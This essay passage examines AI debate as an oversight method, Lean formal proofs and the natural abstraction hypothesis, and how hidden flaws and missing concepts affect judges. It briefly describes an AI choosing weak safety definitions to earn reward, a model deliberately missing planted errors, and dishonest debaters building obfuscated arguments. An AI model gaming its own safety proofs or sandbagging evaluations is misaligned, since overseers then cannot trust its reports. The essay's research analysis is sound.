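One of the problems concerns two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, and who play many copies of a game at once. If they cannot win a single copy every time, their chance of winning all the copies should shrink as the number of copies grows. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that it shrinks at least polynomially, for example like 1/n, which gives 1% for 100 copies. OpenAI proved that it shrinks exponentially, for example like 0.9ⁿ, which gives about 0.003%. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that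 OpenAI's proof starts where his left off and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his strategy. He presumed that it was correct, partly because it had a Lean version, but said he would need some time to digest it.

Quanta Magazine reports that a proof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, constructs an object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. An OpenAI researcher formally proved a version of the result. The mathematician Abouzaid told the magazine that the formal version was giving the community confidence in the result, but that the effort to digest Alpöge's proof and connect it with the formal one had "just begun". Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that critics found the Riemann proof hasty and hard to read, even though the Lean community had confirmed it.

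None of these specialists describes an idea that people studied at length and failed to learn. That is mildly encouraging, but most of the proofs were only weeks old, and mathematicians can take years to absorb another person's difficult proof. It is also hard to tell how much of an idea came from the AI. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, its method resembled one that Alpöge and another mathematician, Buckmaster, had used. OpenAI's Bubeck denied that the two mathematicians' work had influenced the company, and Scientific American noted that the origins of AI's mathematical ideas are notoriously hard to trace.

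### Claims that nobody can formalise

Nobody can hide a false step in a Lean proof, but only because mathematics has exact definitions. To get the same guarantee that an AI system's plan is safe, someone would first have to define "safe" in Lean.

A proof that a plan keeps the diamond in the vault safe depends on the definition of "safe". If it means that the camera will show the diamond, a plan that puts a picture in front of the camera can be correctly proved safe. If it means that the diamond will stay in the vault, someone has to specify what counts as the diamond in the AI system's model of the world, which was the original difficulty. The proof would also hold only for the vault as described, and a thief could use a tunnel that the description left out. Economic policy is harder still, because a definition of a wise policy would have to fix how much unemployment is worth accepting for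 lower inflation, and people who disagreed about the policy would then disagree about the definition.

Some computer programs fall between these extremes. A programmer can prove that a program sorts a list correctly, but has to state the requirement carefully. If the only requirement is that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a large piece of software, the full list of requirements may be very long, and people may think of some only after something goes wrong.

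*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of AI on physics problems that had definite answers but no formal statements. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them according to the answer key. Raju's team then showed Astra the human solutions to the others and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and in most cases it was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, so roughly four or five answers in the key had been wrong.

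The experts could confirm these errors without Lean because Astra, like an honest debater, pointed to particular steps they could recalculate. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check his old papers, one a day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

Huxiu notes that AI could produce a consistent theory of quantum gravity that nobody could test, because detecting quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond current technology. Lean could confirm that the theory had no faulty steps, but not that it described the universe.

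The risk of formalising the wrong claim would also grow if developers trained AI systems to prove that their own plans were safe. A system that wrote both the definition of safety and the proof would earn the same reward for a weak definition as for a strong one, and weak definitions are easier to satisfy. The Yang–Mills committee guarded against a weak statement by writing its own tests, which took five leading experts at least two weeks for a single theorem, in a field where researchers had spent decades working out what the theorem should be.

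## Whether shared concepts would expose hidden flaws

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a debater can describe a flaw in words that the judge knows or can learn, but the debater still has to find it. Shared concepts would help when the difficulty is translating expert reasoning into lay terms. They would not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem, because two debaters can share every concept with the judge and still not know which step is wrong.

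### How an expert can know the answer and miss the flaw

Barnes and Christiano assume that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Experts combine the two, using concepts learned from experience to reach an answer in a few steps. A layperson who lacks those concepts needs a much longer argument, which may be organised quite differently from the expert's reasons. The expert may also trust the concepts only because they have always worked, and have no argument for them from simpler principles.

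The iceberg puzzle is a small example. Anyone who knows that a floating object displaces its own weight in water can solve it in about three steps. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out an honest argument for lay judges, it had more than 20 claims after they had finished only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose on one of the claims because there was no good quotation to support it. To fix this, the debater would have to discuss every force on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the surrounding air.

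An expert's knowledge may therefore be of little help in refuting a false argument made in lay terms. The expert is sure that the conclusion is wrong, but the false step may involve something experts never need to consider.

Sometimes knowing the right concept does expose the flaw. If one black square and one white square are cut out of a chessboard, 31 dominoes can always cover the other 62, as the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved. His proof uses a closed loop that passes through every square once, always moving to a neighbouring square. The colours alternate along the loop, so the two holes divide it into stretches with an even number of squares, and dominoes laid end to end cover each stretch.

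A dishonest debater might claim that no covering exists and argue by cases, saying that none has a horizontal domino in the bottom left corner and none has a vertical one there. Each case splits again at the next square, and the whole tree is far too big to read. But an honest debater who knows about the loop already has a covering, and at each split they challenge the case that matches it. After at most 31 dominoes, the judge sees a complete covering, which disproves the claim.

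A primality test gives no such guidance. It tells the honest debater that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, but not where they are.

Barnes and Christiano list the conditions under which debate fails in this way:

1. The model has learned concepts, rules of thumb or instincts that let it answer the question quickly.
2. A dishonest debater can build an argument so unlike those concepts that they don't help the model find its flaws.
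3. At least one of the following is true:
   - Every argument that people can follow is so long and unwieldy that the model might miss an error in it.
   - The model would notice an error in some argument that people can follow, but cannot convince the judge of this.

Debate still works on the domino puzzle because the dishonest debater can't build an argument that gets around the covering. It also works on RSA-2048, even though the flaw stays hidden, because the judge can check the whole honest proof. The ball on a string may meet all the conditions for debate to fail. A physicist can answer quickly from conservation of energy, but the false argument is about forces, and the honest argument for a layperson is also long.

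### What shared concepts would change

If people and models use the same concepts, any argument a person can follow is also in terms the model uses. The model could then read a false argument as a physicist reads a colleague's work. The honest argument would also be shorter. A judge who understands displacement can check all three steps of the iceberg argument, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could find a flaw among twenty steps.

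Training might increase the overlap. Barnes suggested on the podcast AXRP that people may lose track of the reasons for their intuitions because they have rarely needed them. Debate rewards models for explaining their reasoning, so training with it might make them better at doing so.

Shared concepts may help least with the last condition on the list, where the model has to convince the judge that it would have noticed a mistake, which is a claim about its own abilities. In his reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expected the worst match for concepts of this kind, such as "easy to understand". A model might therefore share our concept of an electron but have nothing that corresponds to "I would have spotted that". Another commenter asked whether an AI without a concept of "easy to understand" would be bad at persuading people, since it might choose arguments too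 complex for them. If so, honest debaters would be hampered as much as dishonest ones.

Researchers could partly avoid the problem by planting mistakes in a hundred similar arguments and counting how many the model finds. The judge would then need only the percentage found, although the model could deliberately miss some.

### Flaws that stay hidden when everyone shares the concepts

The RSA-2048 example uses only concepts that people learn at school: prime numbers, factors and one number being larger than another. The debaters are copies of one model, so they share all their concepts. In the version of debate that Barnes described to Filan, they can also use each other's internal calculations. Closer agreement between human and machine concepts would not help either debater find the factor.

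Perhaps the debaters lack another concept that would reveal the flaw. One that works for small numbers is the *period*. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 91, the remainders repeat every 12 steps, because 2¹² is 4,096, which is 45 × 91 + 1. The period of 91 is therefore 12. Half of that is 6, and 2⁶ is 64. The number just below 64, 63, shares the factor 7 with 91, and the number just above, 65, shares the factor 13. So someone who knows the period of 91 can find both of its prime factors.

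The same idea applies to RSA-2048, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the period of such a long number in a reasonable time. Both debaters and the judge could fully understand periods and still not know which half of the range contains the smaller factor. Someone may discover a faster method, but for now people and AI systems both lack one, so the difficulty doesn't come from a mismatch between their concepts.

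In the physics debates, both debaters were people who understood the puzzles. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's update noticed that the honest debater had given the same probabilities in the debate about the ball as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter concluded that an expert can generally build a false argument whose flaw an equally good expert can't find. Barnes called this a great summary. But the arguments weren't tested on other experts, so some of the flaws may have been easier to find than they seemed. Barnes also thought that models might be better than people at this kind of deception.

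Mathematics provides firmer evidence. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts have believed some incorrect proofs for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Kempe's readers understood the concepts in the proof, and nobody had tried to hide the error.

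A commenter on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) imagined a product that fails unless all 100 people building it do their jobs correctly. Suppose each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the product fails, the chance that any particular part was faulty is still only about 1.6%, so all 100 workers can honestly say that theirs was probably fine. An honest debater may likewise have only a little doubt about each step of a false argument.

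Another commenter explained why checking work can be harder than producing it. Programmers can keep to the parts of a language they understand well, but a reviewer has to understand whatever the programmer wrote. A dishonest debater has the same advantage, because whoever writes the argument decides how to divide it up.

### Answers a judge can check without the concepts

Debate also doesn't always need shared concepts. Barnes and Christiano note that a debater's argument need not follow the reasoning that led the model to its answer. Ramanujan found house 204 with a continued fraction, but a judge can confirm the answer by adding the house numbers on each side. Similarly, the Lean kernel can check an entire proof without understanding why it works.

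These checks work because the checker can understand both the question and the test. The judge may learn little from the process. Barnes told Filan that a debate transcript should not convince a judge by itself. The transcript shows that an answer is right if every claim the opponent left unchallenged is right, and the judge has to trust that a capable opponent would have challenged the false ones.

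Many expert judgments, such as a doctor's diagnosis based on thousands of earlier patients, have no simple test of this kind. Shared concepts matter much more for these judgments.

### Four combinations

A question can involve missing concepts, hidden flaws, both or neither.

| | The honest debater can find the flaw | The honest debater can't find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has or can learn the concepts | A false claim that 31 dominoes can't cover the damaged chessboard. Debate reaches the right verdict after a short exchange. | The false arguments about RSA-2048 and the ball on a string. Debate reaches the right verdict only if the honest argument is short or stable. Otherwise, each side says that the other has made a mistake somewhere. |
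| The judge can't learn the concepts | A false claim that AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre works in some position. Debate reaches the right verdict if the dispute ends in something the judge can see, such as checkmate. Otherwise, the judge has to guess. | A wrong forecast from Christiano's imaginary stock-market program, which fills in a table of numbers without specifying what they mean. Debate gives no reliable verdict, and people can only wait to see what the market does. |

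If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, fewer questions belong in the bottom row. For example, people might discover that one row of the program's table represents interest rates and another represents oil prices. The debaters could then argue about the forecast in ordinary economic terms. But they might still be unable to say which of a thousand plausible entries was wrong. In that case, the question would move up from the bottom row but not to the left.

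### Plentiful evidence and a judge who misreads it

Stable arguments help with questions in the top right of the table. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob finds a false subclaim by sampling, so he doesn't have to know in advance where it is.

Shared concepts would expose hidden flaws only if there is plenty of evidence that the judge can understand, and if people can easily confirm that a set of subclaims would settle the claim above it. Li and colleagues allow the rule for combining subclaims to reject a correct step that is too hard to verify, and a debater who proposes such a step loses immediately. An honest debater whose best argument uses a concept that people lack must therefore find another argument or lose.

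More evidence doesn't make up for the missing concept either. Suppose there are 99 studies of whether tutoring helps weak pupils. In 66 of them, researchers tutored the children with the lowest scores on a test and found that they did better on a second test, but had no comparison group. Some of the children had probably had a bad day on the first test, so the group's average would have risen without tutoring, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. A judge who has never heard of it may accept all 66 studies.

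Random mistakes by a judge would largely cancel out, but this judge makes the same mistake 66 times, so the argument's conclusion may be wrong even though the argument is stable.

An opponent could explain regression to the mean with dice. If you roll a hundred dice and reroll those that land on 1, their average will rise from 1 to about 3.5, although nobody has improved them. This lesson is easy because people already know the concept and have found good ways to teach it. If the concept were known only to the AI, the opponent would have to invent the lesson, and the judge would have to tell it apart from a misleading one.

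### When a missing concept looks like a hidden flaw

The two problems may be harder to tell apart in a real debate than in the table. One honest debater knows which step is wrong but can explain it only with a concept the judge doesn't have. Another knows only that the conclusion is false. They sound much the same to the judge, because each says the argument contains a mistake but cannot demonstrate it.

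Barnes's description of obfuscated arguments covers both debaters. Barnes wrote that an argument that looks suspicious to an expert can still cause trouble if the expert cannot explain the suspicion to the judge. In that case, a missing concept would be part of the obfuscated-arguments problem, and shared concepts would solve that part.

A missing concept can also keep the debater from finding the flaw. Someone who understands displacement will immediately notice a false statement about it, but may need hours to find the same mistake when it is spread across twenty claims about pressure and forces. Barnes and Christiano's explanation begins with expert concepts because translating them into more basic claims makes arguments long.

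Researchers could measure how often shared concepts expose hidden flaws by using false arguments about physics, each written in one version for experts and another for laypeople. An honest debater would mark the wrong step in each argument before the debate starts, then argue the case before physicists and before laypeople.

| What happens | Likely cause | Would shared concepts help? |
|---|---|---|
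| The debater marks the step and convinces physicists but not laypeople | The lay judges lack a concept | Yes |
| The debater finds the flaw in the expert version but not in the lay version | Translation has buried the flaw | Yes |
| The debater can't find the flaw in either version | The search is too hard | No |

Nobody has published such an experiment, so it isn't clear how many of the flaws in the 2020 physics debates the judges would have recognized if they had known more physics. If they would have recognized most of them, the natural abstraction hypothesis would matter much more for debate than the RSA-2048 example suggests. But it could not solve the whole problem, because factoring RSA-2048 is equally hard in any vocabulary.

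### Wentworth's two disagreements

Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably true, and he traced most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he concluded that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was over whether solutions to problems are generally easy to verify. He put "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being right about that.

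Wentworth argues that verification isn't easy, using objects in his own house as evidence. If he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually expect to find a fault that he would have paid to avoid. He never noticed it because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Buyers and manufacturers agree on what a refrigerator is, but this doesn't help buyers judge one. Wentworth thinks that people who delegate work to AI systems will face the same difficulty, and that HCH, which he strongly rejects, would repeat it at every level.

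Christiano's views, as Wentworth describes them, are nearly the reverse. He expects people to be able to check most of the work they delegate, but in the report he co-wrote about the diamond in the vault, he takes seriously the possibility that an AI system's internal categories match no human concepts. So someone can be hopeful about shared concepts and pessimistic about checking, or the other way round.

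One commenter was not persuaded by the household objects, having usually found, on learning more about popular products, that they contained clever ideas a buyer would never notice. Buyers also have little time, so a fault that takes days of research to find may not have been worth looking for. The commenter thought a sensible overseer could give AI systems tasks that are particularly easy to check. Wentworth himself thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment research to AI, although he doesn't expect this kind of delegation to usually work.

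Another reader found it funny that so many smart people disagreed about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Someone replied that this disagreement was strong evidence that they don't.
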